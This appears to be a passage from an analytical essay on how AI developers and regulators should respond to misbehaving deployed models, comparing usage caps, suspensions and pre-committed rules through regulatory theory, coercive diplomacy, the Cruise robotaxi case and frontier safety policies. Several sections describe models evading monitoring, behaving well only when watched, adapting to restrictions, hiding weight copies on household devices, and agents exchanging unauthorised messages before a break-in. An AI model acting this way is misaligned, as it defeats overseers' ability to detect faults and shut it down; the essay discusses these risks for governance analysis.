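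The severe sanction at the top still matters because it gives firms a reason to settle lower down. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* discusses a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One group had huge powers, such as stopping production on oil rigs, but almost never used them. Braithwaite tentatively suggested that the more severe an agency's last resort, the more the agency can rely on persuasion, though the study could not measure which agencies were most effective.

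### When the enforcer and the offender are the same firm

The pyramid applies fairly directly to a government that regulates AI developers. If the government can only ban a model outright, it has the television regulator's problem, and adding lesser sanctions would make its threats more believable. It would still need the means to impose the heaviest sanction, and Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economies*, warns that such sanctions are expensive and require a capable state.

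The argument changes when a developer restricts its own product. A fine influences a firm because its managers want to avoid another one, but a usage cap does not influence a model this way unless the model anticipates restrictions and plans around them. Gruetzemacher thinks credible containment plans might deter an advanced system from attempting a takeover, though this is speculation about future systems.

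Another difference is that when a regulator moves up the pyramid, the firm bears the losses, whereas a developer that does so bears them itself. Those losses grow with each step, so the developer has a reason to stay at the bottom. The argument is still right that people avoid using measures they consider excessive. This supports giving developers some mild options, but it does not show that they will move on to harsher ones.

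Ayres and Braithwaite recognised this difficulty in firms that police themselves. Such firms often have better inspectors than the government does. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, head office sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew when to expect the visit. But Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that companies are more capable than government of regulating themselves but "not necessarily more willing".

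Its remedy is *enforced self-regulation*. Each firm writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and an internal compliance group enforces them. If management overrules the group, the head of compliance must tell the regulator or face criminal charges. Routine reports stay confidential, because staff who expected the regulator to read everything would write less frankly.

Under this scheme, if an AI company's safety team recommended suspending an agent and the executives chose a usage cap instead, the head of safety would have to report the disagreement. The regulator could then investigate or prosecute, so the developer would again face consequences from an outside enforcer for choosing too weak a response. A purely voluntary staged response has no outside enforcer.

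### Delay and adaptation

Critics of staging argue that each step can become a reason to delay the next. In the earlier example, once the usage cap is in place, the developer expects only 40 units of harm to remain, and suspension would cause 29 more units of loss than the cap. Suspension then seems worthwhile only if the probability of a real fault exceeds 72.5%, up from 30% without the cap.

Waiting is sensible if the cap works as well as the developer believes. If it prevents only 10 units of harm, the developer should suspend the model at about 32% but will wait far too long. The cap can also conceal this mistake, because fewer sessions produce fewer complaints even if the fault is as bad as before.

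Supporters reply that the developer can decide in advance what will trigger the next step. In the hijacked-requests scenario, the company moves from a partial limit to a full shutdown within hours because the team leader has a written plan and the authority to follow it. But the company is fictional, and nobody in the story argues for keeping the model online. A real team leader might face executives worried about revenue and competitors, pressures that O'Brien and colleagues themselves describe.

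Gruetzemacher's rule about verification does not solve the problem either, since it covers when people may relax a measure, not when they must strengthen it. He proposes a threshold based on damage for moving up a class, but officials who wait for that damage before acting will be late whenever the harm spreads quickly.

The other main objection is that a system that notices restrictions may adapt to them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that advanced models may evade monitoring, and that patient human attackers already spread their actions over time so that defenders do not connect them. A model whose hourly activity is capped could do the same. It could also learn from each partial measure something about what its developer has noticed. This weakens the argument for keeping a model in use under close monitoring, because a model that behaves well in tests may also behave well when it detects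 that monitoring.

Supporters can reply that stopping everything does not remove the danger. A deceptive model could behave well during the checks before its return, and a system that had already escaped could hide copies of itself. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that stores its weights across many household devices and restarts when the news suggests that people are relaxing their defences. Supporters can also recommend watching quietly, since O'Brien and colleagues note that cybersecurity defenders sometimes leave an intruder undisturbed to learn who it is and what it wants.

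Quietly watching a model works only if the model can't detect the monitoring, and the developer may not know whether it can. Watching also exposes users to harm in the meantime. A suspended model may still deceive its testers later, but while it is off it cannot probe its restrictions or act on what it has learned. For this to hold, the developer must also stop the copies its own staff are using.

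## The case for stopping at once

Supporters of an immediate stop worry equally that a restricted model may adapt to its limits and that people will get used to them. They argue that staff, rivals and governments soon treat a partial measure as normal business, and take a fault seriously only when the developer gives up something it wants to keep.

### How people adapt to a partial measure

A partial measure depends on a guess about the fault. Microsoft could address Bing's fault by capping session length because it already knew that long conversations triggered it. On the first day of an incident, a developer often doesn't know what triggers the fault. If it guesses wrong, the harm continues while everyone believes the measure is working. Suspending the system, including for internal use, stops the harm whatever the cause, unless the system has already escaped.

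Partial measures also give the company less reason to hurry. Suppose an agent earns $1 million a day and a small team would need 60 days to repair it. A larger team could finish in 20 days for an extra $6 million. If the company has suspended the agent, the larger team is worth paying for, because it saves 40 days of lost revenue, or $40 million. If the company has only imposed a cap that costs 5% of revenue, the larger team saves just $2 million. The company is then better off keeping the small team, and it can still tell the public that it has acted.

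The same pressure could lead a company to declare too soon that a suspended agent has been repaired. Supporters of stopping therefore need a standard for when to resume using it, and preferably someone outside the company to apply that standard.

A lasting restriction can also become an ordinary product setting. By June 2023, Microsoft had raised Bing's turn cap several times, and a new user would have had little reason to see it as a response to misbehaviour. That probably did no harm in a search chatbot, but it could do more harm with an agent that deletes files. If management responds to the first deletion by lowering the agent's hourly limit, the next engineer who sees a deletion has a precedent for treating it as a settings problem, and a competitor whose agent has the same fault can cite the limit as normal industry practice.

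Supporters conclude that the developer should send a signal by choosing a measure that hurts its own interests. Their argument is a plausible account of how people behave, but it rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

### Closing a whole company

Michael Dickens's essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* (June 2026) goes much further with the idea that a stop must hurt. Dickens proposes that one of the leading AI developers, no matter which, should close and announce that it does not want to build something that could kill everyone.

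Dickens disputes the common defence among developers that stopping is pointless because someone else will build the same thing. He doubts that everyone else would carry on unchanged after a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had closed and called its own product horribly dangerous. He expects governments would take the risk of extinction more seriously. At least three AI companies, he writes, have said roughly that they might prefer to slow down but that others would race ahead. If one of them stopped, he argues, the rest would have evidence that coordination was possible.

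Dickens concedes that a closure probably wouldn't bring about regulation or a general slowdown by itself. But he thinks the companies' current approach, which he describes as racing while doing a little safety research, is even less likely to work.

Dickens then considers two objections. The first is that a closed company can do no more safety research. He accepts this loss because he thinks the research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. As an alternative, he suggests that the company could spend its whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money ran out, studying existing models and negotiating access to other companies' new ones. The second objection is that investors might sue. As he understands it, Anthropic could lawfully close because it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include more than profit. He is less sure about OpenAI.

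He ends by challenging people who think a company should shut down at some point, but not yet, to say what conditions would require it, how anyone would know they had been met, and why anyone should believe the company would follow through.

Many of the replies concern how people would interpret the closure. One commenter, David T, thought that outsiders would take it seriously only from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that most people would see any other developer as a loss-making business with an elaborate excuse. Readers who discussed *A frontier AI company should shut down* on LessWrong, another forum, raised the same doubt. One imagined a rival's chief executive telling investors the day after the closure that AI had become incredibly powerful and that his own company had a safer technique. Another commenter, JoshYou, expected a fierce backlash against AI safety among technology executives,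 researchers and politicians.

These replies expose a weakness in the idea that a large sacrifice guarantees attention. A company that is about to fail gives up little by closing, and outsiders may not know how near it was to failure. In a copy of the LessWrong discussion, one participant worried that even Anthropic might seem to be giving in to White House pressure.

Other readers doubted that a company could close at all. Shareholders might refuse, competitors might hire the staff, and the government might demand the model weights. Dickens himself called the chance of any company taking his advice "minimal".

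### From a company to a single model

Several commenters preferred a compromise in which the company stops building new models but keeps serving its existing ones. Aleksei Khvostov summed up the choice as "an exit from the company, or an exit from the race". The compromise makes sense if the danger lies in future models, but it would leave a misbehaving model that is already deployed running.

The reasoning about attention also applies, though less strongly, to suspending a single model. Suspending a best-selling agent is still a costly signal, but outsiders learn about only one product from it. A government that hears of it may think of a car recall and conclude that the company has the problem under control, which is nearly the opposite of the message Dickens wants to send.

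The objections are also weaker when a company suspends only one model, because it keeps its researchers, its other products and its influence, and its staff can study the suspended model in isolation. It can also bring the model back, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after less than three weeks. Suspension sends a smaller signal, but the company gives up much less. Dickens does not estimate how much of the effect would remain. His closing questions about conditions and follow-through apply unchanged to a single model.

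### Losing influence by leaving

In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a roundup of reactions to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argues against one company stopping alone. He was answering the general idea of a one-sided slowdown and does not mention Dickens.

Alexander thinks that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, and only if its researchers and computers stayed idle. He thinks it's more likely that the researchers would find jobs elsewhere and cloud providers would rent the computers to other customers. Progress might then speed up, because the leading project would have more researchers and computers. The most careful developer would also lose its power to lobby for better solutions, and other companies would learn from its collapse not to listen to people who worry about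 AI.

He would rather have a large company use its position. It could promise to slow down if its competitors did, lobby the government, try to persuade the public, and assign staff to work out how a joint slowdown could operate.

Alexander's 10% figure is a guess, and he shows no calculation for it. His mechanism also depends on the stop being permanent. If a developer suspends one model for two weeks, its researchers are unlikely to resign and its cloud providers are unlikely to cancel their contracts. The argument would apply more strongly to a developer that repeatedly suspended its models while its competitors kept theirs running, since customers might gradually leave.

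Alexander is more favourable to a temporary stop. After the break-in OpenAI paused some training, and he called this potentially a big step because it cut into the company's product cycle and profits. He also took it as evidence against the theory that OpenAI had exaggerated the incident for publicity. He said he would change his mind if the company turned out to have needed to rearrange its computers anyway. The same caveat applies to any suspension, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a company already had other reasons to stop.

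Governments may reject a warning even when a company makes a sacrifice to send it. By early September 2026, OpenAI had paused parts of its development, and more than 1,000 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration answered "We can't pause", because China would not. This is some evidence against Dickens's hopes for governments, although pausing training is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than closing.

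### Gradual pressure and ultimatums

The claim that half-measures teach the other side to hold out has a longer history in the study of war. The economist Thomas Schelling used the word *compellence* for threats meant to make an opponent act, as opposed to deterrence, which is meant to keep an opponent from starting something. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that a compellent threat needs a deadline, because an opponent that can always put off complying has little reason to comply now.

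The political scientist Alexander George studied a narrower strategy, *coercive diplomacy*, in which a state uses threats, and at most a little force, to persuade an opponent to stop or undo something it has begun. George and Simons compare seven American attempts in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* and distinguish several forms. An *ultimatum* combines a specific demand, a time limit and a threat of punishment. In a *gradual turning of the screw*, the state announces at the outset that it will increase pressure step by step, but sets no urgent deadline. In the weaker *try-and-see* approach, it makes a demand, takes one limited step and waits for the reaction before deciding whether to do more.

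Suppose a regulator wants a developer to repair a dangerous agent. It could issue an ultimatum, saying it will suspend the agent on Friday unless the developer has repaired it. It could "turn the screw", saying it will cut the number of permitted users by a tenth every week until the repair is complete. Or it could "try and see", cutting the number by a tenth without saying what it will do next. Many staged responses resemble this last approach, because the developer announces a limit without saying what will follow if the limit fails.

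The standard example of failed gradual pressure is the American bombing of North Vietnam in 1965. President Lyndon Johnson wanted the North to stop supporting the war in South Vietnam, and he began with modest air attacks. George and Simons give several reasons why he did not add an ultimatum. He thought his support at home was shaky, and other countries were pressing for negotiations. He may also have feared that the North would call his bluff, since all-out bombing risked drawing China and the Soviet Union into the war.

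Hanoi's leaders apparently concluded that the Americans were bombing mainly to improve their negotiating position, and they saw little sign that Washington would persevere. The Johnson administration's demands on Hanoi were also unclear because it was addressing several audiences at once. The British government likewise saw a lack of will in the limit on Grok that exempted paying users. But Hanoi had another reason to resist, because it was close to uniting the country, its main national goal, so a sharper threat might also have failed.

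George and Simons do not conclude that ultimatums are better. Both of their clear successes, in the Laos crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, involved some form of ultimatum, but so did two of their three clear failures. In 1941 an American oil embargo amounted to an unspoken ultimatum to Japan to leave China, and Japan's leaders chose war. In 1991 Saddam Hussein let a deadline to leave Kuwait pass. President John F. Kennedy's successes also depended on limited demands and substantial concessions. In the book's first edition, *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George, Hall and Simons (1971) warned against concluding from Cuba, as some officials had, that success was largely a matter of national guts.

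According to George and Simons, an ultimatum is more likely to work when the opponent believes that the coercing state cares more about the outcome than the opponent does, that time is short, and that refusal will bring an unacceptable punishment. Clear terms for ending the crisis also help. Gradual pressure may suit cases where an ultimatum would be premature, too risky or politically impossible, but it is unlikely to work when the demand affects something very important to the opponent. George and Simons doubt that success requires an ultimatum, though they admit that their cases cannot settle the question. In a US Army monograph, Stockton (2001) cites Vietnam and NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia as examples of gradual escalation. The 1999 campaign ended with Yugoslav forces leaving Kosovo.

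Like the enforcement pyramid, the comparison fails when the opponent is the model itself, because an ordinary software fault does not respond to threats. George also contrasts persuading an opponent to stop with physically preventing it from continuing. Switching off a hosted model physically prevents it from continuing, so it works even if the model has no beliefs about its developer's will.

The comparison applies better to a regulator pressuring a company, because a company can weigh a threat and choose to delay. If a repair would require a few of the company's engineers, gradual pressure may be enough. If the regulator wants the company to give up its main product, George and Simons would expect gradual pressure to fail.

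### Cruise's robotaxis in 2023

California's treatment of Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, is a test case involving a deployed system. On 10 August 2023, the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later, a Cruise taxi entered a junction on a green light and an emergency vehicle hit it. The passenger went to hospital with what Cruise called non-severe injuries. Another Cruise car, with nobody inside, collided with a vehicle the same night.

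California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed. The Associated Press's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* gives the limits as 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, which were to last until the investigation ended and Cruise had made its cars safer. The DMV also reserved the right to suspend Cruise's permits if it found an unreasonable risk to the public, but it set no deadline or schedule for further cuts.

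On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran her over. It then tried to pull over as a safety manoeuvre, dragging her for 20 feet (Fortune, 2023). Michigan Public (2024) reports that Cruise's first explanations to the public and regulators left out the dragging and focused on the other driver. The DMV said Cruise did not disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning, and that the DMV learned of it only from another agency.

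Federal regulators opened an investigation into several Cruise crashes in mid-October, and on 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Its reasons, listed in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), included that the vehicles were dangerous and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV set no end date but told Cruise how to apply to get the permits back. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver on board.

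In August the DMV had only a weak case for an immediate stop. The worse of the two crashes had caused minor injuries, and Cruise gave a reasonable explanation, that buildings had blocked the view and the emergency vehicle was in the oncoming lane to get around a red light. Cruise added that its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in seven months, though it did not say how many of those encounters had gone badly. Its cars had a record of unexpected stops and other erratic behaviour, but nothing reported about the August crashes suggested that a car might drive on with a person underneath it.

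Halving the fleet probably lowered the chance of another crash because fewer cars were on the road, but it did not change how the remaining cars drove. In August, the DMV could have gone further and required safety drivers, which would still have allowed development of the service to continue. A person at the wheel might have kept the car still after it hit the pedestrian.

The case for a full stop was much stronger on 3 October. Even by Cruise's incomplete account, a driverless car had run over a pedestrian six weeks after the DMV restricted the fleet. The DMV could reasonably have suspended the permits for a few days until it had the complete video and had checked what the car did after the impact. Instead, Cruise kept its driverless permits for another three weeks. A partial measure depends on good information, and much of the DMV's information came from the company it was restricting.

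Cruise's failure to inform the regulator may not have been deliberate. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that in meetings with regulators, staff had played or tried to play a video showing the dragging. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the firm's conclusion that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Welch's *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (2024) reports that the firm also found executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators. A harsher commentary from Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford's law school, held that Cruise had misled the public, whatever it told the agencies.

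The August limit was not treated as routine, and it prompted some San Francisco officials to ask the state to hold the permit hearing again, The Robot Report noted. But Cruise changed far more after the suspension. Within days it stopped its driverless cars across the country, and its chief executive later resigned. That fits the claim that only a painful stop makes a company listen. By then, however, a pedestrian had been badly injured, and Cruise faced a federal investigation and an accusation that it had misrepresented safety information. Any of these might have forced the same changes.

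## The case for rules fixed in advance

Supporters of rules fixed in advance care more about what the developer published before the incident than about the size of the first step. They look for the trigger, the steps that would follow it and the resumption standard, because a full suspension can mean little if the developer may end it whenever it likes. Even a usage cap can be a serious response if everyone already knows what would make the developer tighten it.

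Suppose a developer publishes a rule for its coding agent in January. Under the rule, staff will limit the agent to reading files if it exceeds its permissions 5 or more times in 10,000 tasks. If the violations continue for another 48 hours, staff will suspend it until an outside tester measures a rate below 1 in 10,000. In June the agent reaches the limit and staff make it read-only. The step is mild, but operators know that a suspension may follow within two days and what would end it. When X limited Grok's image tool and when Microsoft capped Bing's conversations, outsiders didn't know whether a suspension might follow or what would end one.

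A developer that sets its rules before an incident doesn't yet know which product will fail, how much that product will be earning or which rival will be about to launch. Once an incident happens, the developer knows all of this, and any of it can be a reason to wait. A rule also helps with delay between steps. Capping usage can make suspension look less worthwhile, but a developer that has already promised to suspend the system as the next step has less room to reconsider.

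### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) applies this idea to a whole industry. In its scheme, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work and notifies the other developers, who pause their own related work. They then analyse the capability, put precautions in place and resume only once they reach specified safety thresholds.

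Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange a pause. In the first, pausing is voluntary and public pressure is the only sanction. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have all agreed to pause if any one model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. They see antitrust law as a particular obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

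Their trigger is a capability found in a test. For a deployed system that misbehaves, the trigger would be its conduct, such as a count of violations, and the pause would be a restriction on its use. The scheme also sets a higher bar for resuming than for pausing, which is especially useful for deployed systems.

### Why resuming should be harder than pausing

Suppose the developer of the coding agent checks 10,000 tasks every week, using test tasks while the agent is suspended. For simplicity, the developer suspends the agent as soon as it counts 5 violations. A hurried repair then lowers the agent's true violation rate to 4.5 per 10,000 tasks. The weekly count will vary by chance. If violations occur independently, the probability of counting *k* violations is *λ*<sup>*k*</sup>e<sup>−*λ*</sup>/*k*!, where *λ* is the true rate per 10,000 tasks.

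With a single threshold at 5, the half-repaired agent fails in about 47% of weeks. The developer would switch it on or off about 25 times a year, even though the agent had not changed. Operators could not plan around the suspensions, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously.

Suppose the agent may return only if the measured rate is below 1, which in a sample of 10,000 means no violations. The half-repaired agent has about a 1% chance of passing in any week, so it will probably stay off until engineers repair it properly.

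| True rate per 10,000 tasks | Chance of 5 or more violations in a week (suspend) | Chance of none (resume) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 47% | 1% |
| 2 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.2 | About 2 in a million | 82% |

A well-repaired agent, with a true rate of 0.2, usually returns after the first check and almost never triggers another suspension. The middle row shows the drawback of the gap. That agent will usually keep running if it has never reached 5, but will have difficulty returning if it has been suspended. Treating the same fault in two ways is defensible, because a developer that has just seen its agent fail has less reason to trust its understanding of the agent.

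One week without violations is also weak evidence of a low violation rate. An agent with a true rate of 3 per 10,000 tasks would still produce no violations in about 5% of 10,000-task samples. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 per 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a violation. A good resumption standard therefore specifies the size of the test as well as the rate. Alaga and Schuett don't specify which precautions would be adequate for each dangerous capability, so someone still has to choose the numbers.

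### What developers have promised to do after release

An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared three developers' policies. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient, and all three allowed for later changes to the policies themselves.

Such conditions are much more about what a model can do than how it has behaved. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The framework is meant for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that deletes one customer's database does far less harm than that.

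If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence after release that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It sets no deadline and does not commit to any particular measure in response. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards and tries to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which in practice favours a staged response. The company's leaders can reject the group's advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

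OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts in internal work is much closer to a real trigger, but OpenAI has published no standard for starting again. After pausing research runs in July, it decided workload by workload what could safely resume.

OpenAI has since made its controls broader and faster. It now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also reports a "Control Room" that can stop further model output in a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. Staff still need a rule for when to give that order and when to lift it.

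### OpenAI's promise to halt

One trigger in the framework sounds absolute. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's reason is that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

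The clause was first tested on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls and let the rest continue. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and set out safeguards for it. By 5 November, OpenAI was releasing another Critical-rated model to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

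OpenAI can argue that it kept its word. In August it had not formally decided that Astra was Critical, and when it did, it published safeguards the same day. But that argument depends on OpenAI's own reading of its rule. Most people who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected a more complete halt.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a revision only on 18 August, saying recent progress called for a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the thresholds it described. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by the end of November 2026, so Astra received its rating under the old one.

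### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic had made a clearer promise and gave it up. Its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy divided models into safety levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the commitment also covered deployment.

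Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with provision for outside review. The July update, version 3.4, keeps this structure. GovAI stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguard.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. According to GovAI, the company argued that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because otherwise a careful company falls behind, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement in which the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports a different reason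 from a board member, who said the company wanted to respond more flexibly than "tying [ourselves] to the mast" would allow.

The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. He expected the song to change his mind and wanted to be unable to act on the change. Supporters of fixed rules likewise want developers to bind themselves in advance, so that they cannot act on a later change of mind.

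OpenAI's framework includes an exception for competition, stated in advance. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions leave OpenAI plenty of discretion, but outsiders can at least check whether it made the announcement.

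### The missing resumption standard

In August 2026 critics called OpenAI's exit condition circular. The company has to halt until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it had never published one. It could therefore set the standard itself and resume as soon as it had written something down.

The condition requires OpenAI to produce a standard, but OpenAI does so after the trigger has been reached, when it already knows which standard would let work continue. In July, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that several weeks earlier it had restored staff access to a misbehaving model after replaying some of the model's failures under new monitoring. It had not published beforehand what result would count as a pass.

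The critics also complained that, across the industry, the numbers in developers' frameworks, if any, describe only how capable a model must be before the developer has to act. The frameworks describe what must be true before work resumes with phrases such as "an acceptable level" of risk. The critics allowed one exception, a scale from the research organisation RAND that grades the protection of model weights by the attackers it could withstand. Anthropic's new policy reduces Level 4 on that scale to a recommendation for the industry.

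Some of the missing numbers may exist privately. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but outsiders haven't seen these thresholds and so can't check them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing a framework for it. Its November account of risk management adds safety reviews of whether protections are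 "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access, one before the model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each new capability threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the test for passing the first threshold focus on *monitorability*, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The thresholds would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI gave no figure for the monitorability a model would need.

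The criticism therefore still largely holds. OpenAI has named a property it would examine but has not published a passing score, and no other leading developer appears to have published one. The November proposals also concern building more capable models. If OpenAI suspended an agent now, the agent's operators could not tell from those proposals what conditions it would have to meet to be restored.

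### Legal triggers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93 it can request that a company reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold talks with the company and make any resulting promises binding. A company that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission decides when to use this power, and no set number of incidents obliges it to act.

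California and New York have laws with firm triggers for reporting safety incidents, but these reporting duties don't require the developer to restrict the model. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting.

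SB 53 may matter more for requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A voluntary promise can become enforceable once it is in that document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers its released models and some internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around its overseers.

Courts may soon have to consider such risks. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

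### Unforeseen faults and rewritten rules

A rule fixed in advance covers only the misbehaviour that its writers foresaw. A rule that counts forbidden files, for example, would not have been triggered by the unauthorised messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. A rule can also be triggered by mistake. If an error in a permissions list makes harmless files count as forbidden, the developer has to suspend a useful agent.

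Supporters can answer the first problem well by adding a general trigger based on what staff can't explain, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does, and by treating every written step as a minimum that staff may exceed. False triggers are harder to deal with, because someone needs the power to overrule the rule, and an executive who simply doesn't want to stop could use the same power. The developer could allow overrides but publish the reason for each one, or report it to a regulator, as in the scheme Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for companies that police themselves.

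The other objection is that a company can rewrite its rules when they become inconvenient, and recent experience supports it. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy did bind the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI developers worthless.

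A company can also do less than it promised without formally changing the promise. In September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, giving them "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge. The agreements may still make later promises easier to check. Apollo Research, one of the four, will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

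Supporters of fixed rules can reply that a published promise at least lets outsiders see when a company abandons it. Anthropic had to explain itself in February because it had published a promise in 2023. SB 53 adds some similar pressure by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

A developer could better protect its rules by promising that no amendment will take effect for 90 days, or at any time during an open incident. Under such a promise, OpenAI would have had to define its Critical standard well before Astra approached it, or stop work on the model in the meantime. Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge by giving notice, and a developer could drop the 90-day promise in the same way. To prevent that, someone else has to be able to enforce the promise, such as a regulator or operators with the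 promise in their contracts.

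## Does a partial restriction look unserious?

The theory of costly signals implies that a partial restriction looks unserious if a company with no intention of fixing the fault could have imposed it just as easily. This is a narrower claim than saying that observers dismiss anything short of a full stop. Grok is a useful test because X imposed two partial restrictions within a week in January 2026, and officials received them very differently.

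### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to convince others that it means what it says. The first is *sinking costs*, in which the government spends money now, such as on mobilising troops, that it cannot recover whatever happens next. The second is *tying hands*, in which the government makes a public commitment that will lose it support if it backs down but adds no expense if it follows through.

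If a developer turns off a profitable feature for a week, it loses a week's revenue. If it instead promises to turn the feature off on Friday unless the fault is gone, it loses nothing at first, but breaking the promise would embarrass it in front of customers and regulators. The promise therefore makes the shutdown more likely, whereas revenue already lost gives the developer no reason to take the next step.

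In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also raises the risk of war, because a leader who cannot easily back down may have to fight. A developer that ties its hands similarly risks having to carry out a shutdown that turns out to be unnecessary.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) traces the longer list of four mechanisms to Quek (2021). The CSET brief discussed earlier (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies that list to AI.

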